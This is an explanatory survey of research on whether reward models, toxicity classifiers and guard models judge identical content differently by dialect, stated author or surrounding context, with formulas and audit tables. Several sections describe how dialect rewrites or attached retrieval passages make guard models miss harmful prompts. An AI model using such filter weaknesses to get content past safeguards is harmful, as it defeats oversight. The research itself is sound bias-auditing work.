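# Whether reward models and safety classifiers judge the same text differently by dialect, source and community

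## What a learned judge sees, and what it means for its verdict to depend on context

Learned judges are models trained to give a verdict on a text. AI companies use them where human reviewers would be too slow or too expensive. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. Safety classifiers label text as toxic, harmful or against a policy, and operators use them to block messages. Language-model judges are general-purpose language models prompted to rate, compare or label texts, often for a benchmark.

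The same content can reach a judge in different dialects, under different names, at the bottom of an angry thread, or from a forum with its own rules. These are all examples of community context, which is anything that indicates which group a text comes from or addresses. Researchers have run many experiments on whether verdicts change when only this context changes. Whether they should change is a separate question, because a judge that ignored context would give the same verdict in every context but would often be wrong.

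### Three kinds of judge, by input and output

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x, y)$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build one. Developers start from a fine-tuned language model and add a layer that turns its internal state into a single number. They show human labellers two answers to the same prompt and record which one each labeller prefers. Then they adjust the model until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The score has no unit and no set maximum. A company can use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers or to train a chatbot, in which case skewed scores can shape the chatbot's behaviour.

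A safety classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system acts. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) presents a typical setup, a screening tool that refuses any Bangla prompt with an unsafe score of 0.43 or more. The developers chose this threshold to balance missed threats against false alarms, and they also kept a stricter setting of 0.35. A prompt that scores 0.40 is refused only under the stricter setting, though the model gives it the same score under both.

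The best-known safety classifier is Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1 that doesn't correspond to how severe a comment is or to how many people would object to it. Researchers mostly turned the score into a yes or no, using thresholds they chose study by study and often didn't report. The service will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

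Newer safety classifiers, which developers call guard models when they screen an AI system's inputs and outputs, are themselves language models. An input guard reads the user's query, and an output guard reads both the query and the chatbot's response. The operator wants a verdict of safe or unsafe, but some guards produce a different kind of output. *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents, had to convert the outputs of several guards before comparing them. ShieldGemma-9B produces scores for the words "Yes" and "No", while Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the paper counted as unsafe. The verdict reported for a guard therefore depends partly on how the evaluator chose to convert its output.

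A language model needs no special training to act as a judge. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard method of inserting a question and a candidate answer into a prompt template and asking for a score from 1 to 10. The template strongly affects the absolute scores. Telling the judges to be strict lowered the average score for ordinary answers from about 8.5 to about 5.5.

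These differences in input determine which kinds of context can affect a verdict. Perspective API scores a short text without seeing the thread, author or forum, so the same string gets the same score everywhere. Dialect can still affect the score because it is in the words themselves. A reward model or an output guard also receives the prompt, which can include context, and a language-model judge can receive anything that fits in its template.

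### Three paired tests that people run together

The basic experiment is a paired test, in which researchers give the judge the same content twice with one contextual feature changed and compare the verdicts. "Same content" covers three different designs, and some support stronger conclusions than others.

One design keeps the text the same and changes its stated source. Xu and colleagues put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" before an unchanged answer, naming a strong or an outdated model as its author. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." before the same response and check which version the reward model scores higher. In this second setup, the label becomes part of the response, and stating the speaker's gender is a slightly odd way to begin an answer to most questions. Comparing one label with another is therefore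 more informative than comparing a label with no label.

Another design keeps the text the same and changes what surrounds it. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), She, Peterson and colleagues attached five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries, as a chatbot with a search function would. Across five guard models, the verdict on the query changed in 10.9% of cases on average. In the matching test on chatbot responses, the verdict on the response changed in 8.4%.

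When the string is identical, the added context is nearly the only explanation for a different verdict. The main alternative is randomness, since a language model that samples its output can give different answers to the same input. She and colleagues removed most of this randomness by running the guards at temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely output every time. Researchers who sample outputs need to know how often the verdict changes when the input stays the same.

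The dialect design is weaker in this respect, because the texts it compares are not identical. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used rule-based software to rewrite prompts and responses from Standard American English (SAE), the prestige variety, into African American English (AAE), the variety associated with Black Americans. (The paper calls them White Mainstream English and African American Language.) "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", which drops the verb "is" and the possessive ending, as AAE grammar allows.

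A difference in verdicts now has at least two possible causes, the dialect and flaws in the rewriting. Three AAE speakers checked the grammar rules on more than 2,500 sentence pairs and by majority vote found each rule acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. But a long answer triggers many rules. If five changes each succeeded at that minimum rate, and the errors were independent, about 36% of such answers would contain at least one mistake. A second set of rules changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. Linguistics students who speak AAE rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so a judge could mark the text down for awkwardness instead of dialect. Mire and colleagues acknowledge that the translation tools make mistakes. They also have to assume that people would still prefer the same answer in each pair after both have changed dialect.

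Dialect tests are still informative, but a score gap between dialects needs a check that a gap between two author labels doesn't. Ideally, that check is a second run on pairs that people wrote.

### Warranted and unwarranted change

Suppose a verdict does change. That may be a fault in the judge, or it may be the judge working properly.

A change in the verdict is warranted if informed human readers also change theirs when given the same context. Reclaimed slurs are the standard example. A word that is abuse from an outsider can be a greeting between members of the group it targets, and a reader who learns who is speaking will rightly change their mind. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a sentence's meaning depends on the conversation, the community's norms, and who is speaking to whom. Perspective API has access to none of this. The studies Hartmann and colleagues review found that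 it flags reclaimed slurs too often and labels replies that argue against hate speech as hateful.

A change in verdict is unwarranted if the context that caused it is irrelevant to what is being judged. When Xu and colleagues put "GPT-2:" in front of answers to grade-school maths problems, the judge Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 0.22 points on average, although the label did not change the arithmetic in the answers.

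Consistency, then, shouldn't be the goal. Perspective API would score perfectly on any test that varied only the author or the thread, because it can't receive either, and this is why it fails on reclaimed slurs. She et al. require a guard to give the same verdict with and without the added passages. That seems fair for their setup, since a harmless encyclopaedia passage doesn't make a harmful request any safer. It would be a bad requirement if the added text were the conversation the message replied to. Even in their data, some of the changes were improvements. On average, 72% of the changed verdicts on queries went from right to wrong, and the rest went from wrong to right.

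Human readers are an imperfect standard, because they have prejudices too. A panel might also mark down an answer because of the name attached to it, and its agreement with the model wouldn't make the lower mark fair. "Informed" readers should therefore mean people who know the dialect or the community and who are answering the question that the judge is supposed to answer. The question matters as much as the readers, because an author's name may well bear on whether to trust an unsupported claim but has no bearing on whether a sum is correct. Kumar and colleagues likewise write that a reward model's sensitivity to a speaker label is not inherently a problem.

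### Why raw reward scores don't compare across prompts

Reward models come with an extra trap, and it follows from the mathematics of how developers train them. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

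The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and larger differences push the result towards 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Now add some amount $g(x)$, which may depend on the prompt but not on the response, to both scores:

$$\big(r(x, y_1) + g(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y_2) + g(x)\big) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

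The added amount cancels, so the preference probability stays exactly the same. Call $g(x)$ a prompt-level offset.

Suppose a user asks the same question once in SAE and once in AAE, and the model scores the same two answers each time. The answers score 2.0 and 1.0 with the SAE prompt, and 0.5 and -0.5 with the AAE prompt. The difference is 1.0 in both cases, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.73, so the model gives the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred under either prompt. Both scores are 1.5 lower with the AAE prompt, which looks like a heavy penalty on the dialect, but the drop doesn't affect anything that depends only on choosing between the two answers.

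Training doesn't determine the offset either. The training loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one, so $g(x)$ cancels out here too. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma. In a second lemma, they state that two reward functions that differ only by an offset lead to the same optimal chatbot under the standard training objective. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had to deal with the offset when they combined several reward models, because each model could have a different one for the same prompt. They added a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero. In the example above, this would move the SAE scores from 2.0 and 1.0 to 0.5 and -0.5, which would remove the apparent dialect penalty.

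*ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about whole domains. If labellers only ever compare poems with poems and code with code, the data gives no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Safety classifiers' scores are easier to compare because, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, a model trained on labels for individual texts, such as toxicity labels, isn't free to shift its scores by an arbitrary constant. If a toxicity classifier gives 0.3 to a sentence in SAE and 0.6 to the same sentence in AAE, such a constant can't explain the gap.

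*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. For six open reward models on the HelpSteer2 dataset, the share was 34 to 64%, while for human ratings of the same answers it was about zero. For two Claude models prompted as judges, it was 46% and 50%, so the pattern isn't confined to reward models.

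The prompt-level part of a score can carry real information about quality, though. In HelpSteer, an older dataset, human ratings also varied by prompt, and differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variation. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score and then kept the top 30% of answers, the selected answers got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. We therefore can't tell from raw scores alone whether a gap between two prompts is only an offset.

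Experimenters can avoid this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the response. Both scores then include the same offset, so the difference between them reflects the responses. Mire and colleagues do this in one of their tests, where they score an SAE answer and an AAE answer to the same AAE prompt. If the prompt has to change, experimenters can compare how the model ranks the answers under each version of the prompt, or how far apart the answers' scores are.

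### The measures

Four statistics appear often in these experiments. The flip rate is the share of paired items on which the verdict changes. It can be calculated without knowing the correct verdicts, so it doesn't distinguish corrections from new mistakes. It also depends on the threshold. With a cut-off of 0.43, a change in score from 0.42 to 0.44 counts as a flip, but a change from 0.50 to 0.95 doesn't.

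Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, so it allows comparison between judges that score on different scales. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, unfavourable cues lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 0.85 points on average, a d of -0.58.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two people each mark a random 90% of comments as safe, they will agree on 82% of the comments, and their kappa will be 0.

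The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a classifier flags as harmful. Comparing this rate between dialects is the most direct way to find out whose ordinary speech gets blocked. But someone first has to label which texts are harmless, and a labeller who misreads AAE will mislabel some of them too.

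## Toxicity and safety classifiers reading African American English and other dialects

In 2019, two groups of researchers reported that classifiers that detect abuse on Twitter flagged African American English (AAE) much more often than other English. Both groups used a tool that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. The tool's developers had matched tweets to US census data on the neighbourhoods they came from, so "AAE" in these studies means wording typical of Black neighbourhoods, used by people whose race was unknown.

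### The 2019 findings

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five collections of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. They ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on Davidson's own collection labelled 17.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the largest collection labelled 17.8% of the AAE tweets abusive, against 8.0% of the others. Only one label was more common among the white-aligned tweets, with one classifier labelling 0.3% of them racist, against 0.1% of the AAE tweets.

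These weren't paired tests, because the two sets of tweets differed in content, and some words that appear often in abusive tweets were more common in the AAE set. A spelling of the n-word ending in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, was fifteen times as common there. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained this word. The classifier trained on Davidson's data now labelled a smaller share of the AAE tweets as hate speech (57.8% against 64.5%) but a larger share as offensive (41.8% against 34.7%). In tweets containing a common sexist insult, most of the gaps were small, though one classifier labelled 7.4% of the AAE tweets as hate speech and only 2.7% of the others. Vocabulary seems to explain a good part of the original gap but not all of it.

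Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, got closer to holding the content fixed by measuring how often a classifier flagged tweets that human labellers had not marked as offensive. A classifier trained on the same Davidson dataset flagged 46.3% of these AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. On a second dataset, the false-positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

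They also checked that the gap didn't depend entirely on the dialect tool, using tweets from survey participants who had stated their race. The classifier gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by African American participants and 13.5% for tweets by White participants. This gap is smaller, which makes sense because many African Americans don't tweet in AAE, or only do so some of the time.

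### How labels made without context become a classifier's bias

The classifiers learned from human labels that already correlated with dialect. In the Davidson dataset, tweets with a higher estimated probability of being AAE were more likely to be labelled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42), but the correlation with the "hate speech" label was about zero (-0.06).

Sap and colleagues tested whether context would change such labels. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to say whether each tweet was offensive to them, and whether it could seem offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect, with instructions to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The researchers encouraged a third group to consider the author's likely race directly. Each tweet got five ratings per condition.

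Workers who saw only the tweet said that AAE tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. That share fell to 33.1% when the dialect was stated and to 30.1% when race was stated. The share of "offensive to you" ratings fell from 26.9% to 18.0% when race was stated. It also fell to 23.2% when the dialect was stated, but that drop wasn't statistically significant.

So labels depend on what labellers know about the author. It is less clear whether the lower figures are right. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that people who notice a task is about race may hold back to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also had no panel of AAE speakers rating the same tweets, which one would want before calling the change warranted.

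A classifier trained on labels assigned without context can make more errors than the labellers did. Suppose 100 harmless training tweets contain the same AAE expression and labellers mark 60 of them offensive. If nothing else in the tweets helps predict the label, the classifier minimises its training error by scoring each of them 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all 100, including the 40 that the labellers did not mark offensive.

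The sampling method adds to the problem. Researchers built the Davidson dataset by searching Twitter for terms from a crowdsourced dictionary of hate speech. Some of these terms are common in AAE, so the search returned many AAE tweets containing them and few other AAE tweets. Sap and colleagues' classifier was more accurate on AAE test tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), even though it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets. These figures are compatible only if labellers had marked about 88% or more of the AAE test tweets as offensive. The 46.3% therefore comes from a small share of the AAE test tweets, and a developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked best on AAE.

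More committed labellers don't obviously solve this. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested, but the classifier trained on it still flagged AAE tweets as sexist almost twice as often as the other tweets (2.3% against 1.2%).

Labellers' beliefs can also bias their ratings. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the US rate 15 posts and then fill in questionnaires, including a standard scale of racist beliefs. People who scored higher on this scale tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of -0.57. Across this study and a second one with 571 posts, people with such beliefs were also more likely to rate AAE posts as toxic. A classifier trained heavily on their labels would learn to flag Black users' ordinary speech and let through some of the abuse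 aimed at them.

### Perspective API and its closure

Perspective API, Google Jigsaw's free toxicity scorer, also learned from crowdsourced labels, given by raters who had no information about the author. In 2019, Sap and colleagues tested it on two sentences that mean the same thing to AAE speakers, neither of them toxic to those speakers. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%. *Annotators with Attitudes* also compared Perspective's scores with the answers from the study's own raters. On anti-Black posts, the scores agreed more closely with the raters who scored high on racist beliefs.

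Outsiders could measure this bias but couldn't trace its cause. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw didn't document who its labellers were or how the labelling worked. The company also retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The 95% score above dates from 2019, and later versions may have scored the sentence differently.

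Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another tool when the service closes at the end of 2026. It accepted requests for access only until February. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Perspective's definition of toxicity will outlast it, however. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, an open model from Detoxify's developer, and found that it scored AAE text on average 1.8 times as high as SAE text for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". If typical scores for identity hate are close to zero, though, an eightfold difference may push very few posts over a threshold.

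### Language models as toxicity judges

Unlike Perspective, a language-model judge can receive instructions about dialect. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three small open models: Aya-23, Phi-3 Mini and a cut-down version of Mistral NeMo. The test used English statements that people had rated for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Software and machine translation converted these into 60 varieties across 10 language groups, with AAE among the ten English dialects. The prompt told the models to expect statements in various dialects, which was a weaker version of the hint that Sap's raters got.

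Faisal and colleagues defined three measures of consistency. All of them use accuracy, the share of statements on which the model's rating falls in the same band as the human one. LLM-human consistency is the average accuracy over all $n$ varieties:

$$C_{lh} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Acc}_i$$

Multilingual consistency compares the standard varieties of different languages:

$$C_{ml} = 1 - \text{Variance}(\text{Acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

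Dialectal consistency compares a standard variety with its $m$ dialects:

$$C_{dl} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|\text{Acc}_{\text{standard}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{dialect } j}\right|$$

Averaged over the three models, the scores were 49.15% for agreement with humans, 99.39% for multilingual consistency and 96.22% for dialectal consistency. Faisal and colleagues conclude that agreement with humans is the weakest area, and an accuracy below 50% is poor. But the three scores aren't on comparable scales. The multilingual score is based on variance, and the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so the score can't fall below 75%. NeMo's accuracy ranged from 63.5% in Standard English to under 30% in the two Sotho varieties, yet its multilingual consistency was 98.75%.

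The dialectal score has a different problem. It compares accuracies rather than verdicts. A judge that gets 60 of 100 statements right in SAE and 60 right in AAE has a dialectal consistency of 100%. But the two sets of 60 could share as few as 20 statements, in which case the judge would have changed its verdict on the other 80. A flip rate would show these changes.

The accuracy figures for single dialects are easier to interpret. Aya-23 scored 61.2% on Standard English and 57.1% on AAE, and NeMo scored 63.5% and 59.4%. Both models dropped about four points, but a drop in accuracy could mean they became either harsher or more lenient. The human ratings were for the original English statements, so the comparison assumes that rewriting a statement in a dialect doesn't change how harmful it is.

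### An audit of image-generator filters in five dialects

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) audits the safety filters that screen prompts for image generators and reports the two kinds of error separately. The researchers took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in SAE and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in AAE, Chicano English, Colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English. Unlike the 2019 comparisons, this pairs each dialect prompt with an SAE original.

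NSFW-T, an open text classifier, and OpenAI's Moderation API went wrong in opposite directions:

| Variety | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
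| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in SAE. One such prompt was for a black-and-white photo of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. The SAE version scored 0.07 and the AAE version 0.69, above the threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's API flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety, but it caught fewer harmful prompts in dialect than in SAE. For AAE, the share it caught was 3.1 points lower, a relative drop of about a tenth.

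The results for a third filter, LatentGuard, are less clearly a failure. It caught 52.4% of the harmful AAE prompts and only 37.3% of the SAE originals. Kim and colleagues describe this as over-flagging, although the filter is meant to flag harmful prompts. It also flagged more of the harmless prompts in AAE, 8.1% against 3.8% in SAE.

The main doubt about the audit is whether the rewrites changed only the dialect. No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues had a second model translate them back into SAE, and automatic scoring showed almost no difference from the originals. But some rewrites changed more than the dialect. In one harmful prompt, a boy who was "exhausted" became "tired as hell", and the unmade bed became "all messed up". A filter might react to that wording in any dialect, and translating back into SAE would tend to remove it before scoring.

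### Is this only unfamiliar input?

A sceptic could accept these numbers but deny that they have much to do with dialect. Filters learn mostly from Standard American English, and classifiers often behave erratically on text that differs from their training data. On this view, filters would do just as poorly on badly misspelled Standard American English as on African American English.

Kim and colleagues tested this with typos. They used CLIP, a model that turns text into vectors, to measure how similar each dialect prompt was to its SAE original. Then they put random typos into the original until the misspelled version was equally far from it. They repeated this with five random seeds and subtracted the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect:

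$$\text{Bias gap} = \Delta_{\text{dialect}} - \Delta_{\text{typo}}$$

Writing harmless prompts in African American English raised the share that NSFW-T flagged by 16.79 percentage points. Typos that changed the text by a matching amount raised it by only 0.03 points, so altering the text does not by itself explain the increase.

The results for the other two filters support the sceptic more than the audit's overall conclusion suggests. Typos matched to AAE lowered OpenAI's detection of harmful prompts by 1.16 points, more than a third of the 3.11-point drop for the dialect itself. For Jamaican English, typos accounted for 2.79 points of the 4.60-point drop. LatentGuard's false alarm rate rose by 4.29 points on AAE, and typos accounted for 3.09 of those points.

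The typo test isn't quite neutral either, because typos can garble the words a filter relies on. One harmful prompt described a family member turning into a "grotesque, fleshy monster". NSFW-T scored it 0.77 in SAE, 0.84 in AAE and 0.13 with typos, which had turned "fleshy" into "flesy". Very informal SAE, with slang but correct spelling, would be a fairer comparison.

Kim and colleagues also point to Indian English, which has its own grammar but barely affected the text filters. They conclude that the filters associate toxicity with features of marginalised dialects in particular. The harmful prompts are weak evidence for this, since their Indian English versions were nearly identical to the originals, with a CLIP similarity of 0.97 out of 1. Jamaican English is better evidence that distance from SAE doesn't explain the false alarms. Its harmless prompts were slightly further from SAE than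 the AAE ones (a similarity of 0.67 against 0.69), yet NSFW-T flagged fewer of them than of the SAE originals.

The pattern changes again with PromptGuard, which steers an image generator by adding a learned safety signal to the prompt. By a rough measure, it spoiled about 20% of harmless requests in SAE, 44% in AAE and 40% in Indian English. So a dialect that one safeguard handles well can still cause errors in another.

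Kim and colleagues trained the NSFW-T architecture on Standard American English (SAE) prompts alone, so there were no dialect examples that anyone could have mislabelled. The resulting filter's false-positive rates on dialects still differed from its SAE rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. When just 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, the gap fell to about 0.1 points. Too little dialect in the training data can evidently produce a dialect penalty even without prejudiced labellers, although random typos don't reproduce it.

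This also suggests that retraining filters with a small share of AAE examples could fix the problem, though 1% probably won't be enough. The retrained filters reached nearly 100% accuracy, perhaps because the harmful prompts came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from photo captions, which makes them easier to tell apart than real messages. Extra AAE examples also help only if they are labeled correctly, and incorrect labels were the problem in 2019.

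### Why false positives alone mislead

Most early work on dialect measured whose harmless speech gets blocked. In the audit, OpenAI's API differed little by dialect on this measure, flagging about 0.2% of harmless prompts in SAE and no more than 0.3% in any dialect. It harmed dialect speakers by missing more harmful content in dialects than in SAE.

The same standard also fails to distinguish two different faults in NSFW-T. The filter flagged more of both the harmless and the harmful prompts in AAE than in SAE. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful prompts it caught and the share of harmless ones it passed, was 78.0% for SAE and 77.9% for AAE. It apparently separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well in both dialects, but its AAE scores were all shifted upwards. A higher threshold for AAE might fix much of that, if the operator could identify the dialect reliably.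 For Chicano English, balanced accuracy was only 66.2%. The scores were less informative for that dialect, so moving the threshold would mostly reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) studied this distinction across languages instead of dialects. They tested five open systems (a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models) in eleven languages. The test cases came from public collections that native speakers had written or checked. Some were hateful statements that contained no slurs or swearing, and the others were harmless statements that resembled hate speech, such as replies that quoted an insult to object to it.

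For each system that gives a score, they calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a random hateful statement would score higher than a random harmless one. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and 0.5 is chance level. They compared it with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers on the same cases. The system was reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The best system result in English was 0.87, against 0.99 for the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless cases as hateful, which made their accuracy easier to match.

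An audit that measured only false positives would have ranked Hindi speakers as the best treated. The word list flagged none of the harmless statements in romanised Hindi (Hindi in Latin script), the best result for any language, but it also missed all of the hateful ones because its Hindi entries are in a different script. The larger version of Qwen3Guard likewise flagged a smaller share of harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language (19.9%) and missed a larger share of hateful ones (77.1%).

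A system can also over-flag harmless statements and miss hateful ones in the same language. PolyGuard, another of the guard models, flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic statements, more than in any other language. It also missed 15.9% of the hateful Arabic statements, compared with at most 5.7% in the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because raising it would let through more hate and lowering it would block more harmless speech. Native speakers judged most of the same Arabic statements correctly, with a balanced accuracy of 0.86.

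But Arabic may have ranked worst for false alarms by chance. When researchers compare many groups using limited data, the worst can trail by a wide margin even if the system treats them all equally. Sabadin and colleagues estimated how large the gap between the best and worst languages would be by chance alone. For PolyGuard's false alarms, it was 12.6 points, and the observed gap was 12.3. The gap in missed hate was larger than chance would explain, with or without Hindi. Rankings of dialects by error rate need the same check. If a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten dialects, and researchers test 100 cases in each, they should expect a gap of about nine points between the best and the worst.

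All three authors have ties to a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and the paper argues for that kind of system. Its measurements use public data and open models, so others can repeat them. A more serious limitation is that the guard models' developers designed them to judge requests to a chatbot, and many of the test cases aren't requests.

Commercial moderation services also make both kinds of error. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five services, including Perspective and OpenAI's. All five missed too much hate speech that avoided explicit language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. The services relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "black", which causes false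 alarms when the word is used harmlessly and does not help detect indirect hate.

Larger models don't close the gap by themselves. Across nine of the eleven languages that Sabadin and colleagues tested, the average AUC rose from 0.65 with the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the 8-billion-parameter version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

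## Reward models scoring the same content in two dialects

If a reward model scores text lower because of its dialect, a chatbot trained on those scores could learn the same bias. Earlier research on language models suggested that training on human preferences does not remove prejudice against African American English (AAE).

### Covert prejudice in language models

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They adapted a sociolinguistic technique in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers put texts in AAE and SAE into prompts like "a person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely each model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". One pair of texts began "I be so happy when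 I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The prompts never mentioned race.

The models' associations with AAE were more negative than any that experiments had recorded for African Americans since 1933. Yet when a prompt asked about African Americans by name, the top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive. Hofmann and colleagues therefore call the prejudice covert. It also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence. They chose to convict in 68.7% of cases for AAE and 62.1% for SAE. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for SAE.

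Training on human feedback seemed to reduce prejudice when African Americans were named explicitly, but not when they were identified only by dialect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from -2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans by name rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For AAE speakers it went from -1.15 to -1.03, which isn't a statistically significant change. This is a loose comparison, since the two models may differ in other ways, and both are now old. Finding out whether the feedback adds prejudice of its own or merely fails to remove what was already there would require testing the reward models.

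### Seventeen reward models on a translated benchmark

Mire and colleagues tested 17 open reward models with roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve are the ordinary kind, which output a score directly. The other five are chatbots that developers trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preference data without a separate reward model. A DPO chatbot can still serve as a reward model, because one can measure how much its training raised the probability of a reply:

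$$\text{score}(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained chatbot and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from before the preference training.

The test material came from RewardBench, a benchmark in which every prompt has a "chosen" reply and a worse, "rejected" one. The researchers dropped the programming items, because translating a keyword would break the code, and kept 1,843 of the 2,985 items. They ran the prompts and replies through the rule-based software described earlier, which applies ten grammar rules and ten that respell words to reflect pronunciation. A model gets an item right if it scores the chosen reply above the rejected one.

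The 17 models' accuracy ranged from 70% to 89% in Standard American English. Every model was less accurate in African American English, by 1 to 7 percentage points. The average drop was 4 points, or about 74 more mistakes on 1,843 items. For 12 models, the drop was statistically significant.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is "Divide 45 by 9", which the software left unchanged. It translated the chosen reply, "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5", as "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5". The rejected reply, "22.5", had nothing to translate. The smaller of two InternLM2 reward models scored the correct reply higher in SAE but the wrong one higher in AAE.

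This example makes me-too evidence of a sort for two quite different stories.

The reward model may handle African American English (AAE) badly, or its score may be a reasonable response to a garbled sentence. Dropping "is" left "9 5" with no word between the numbers.

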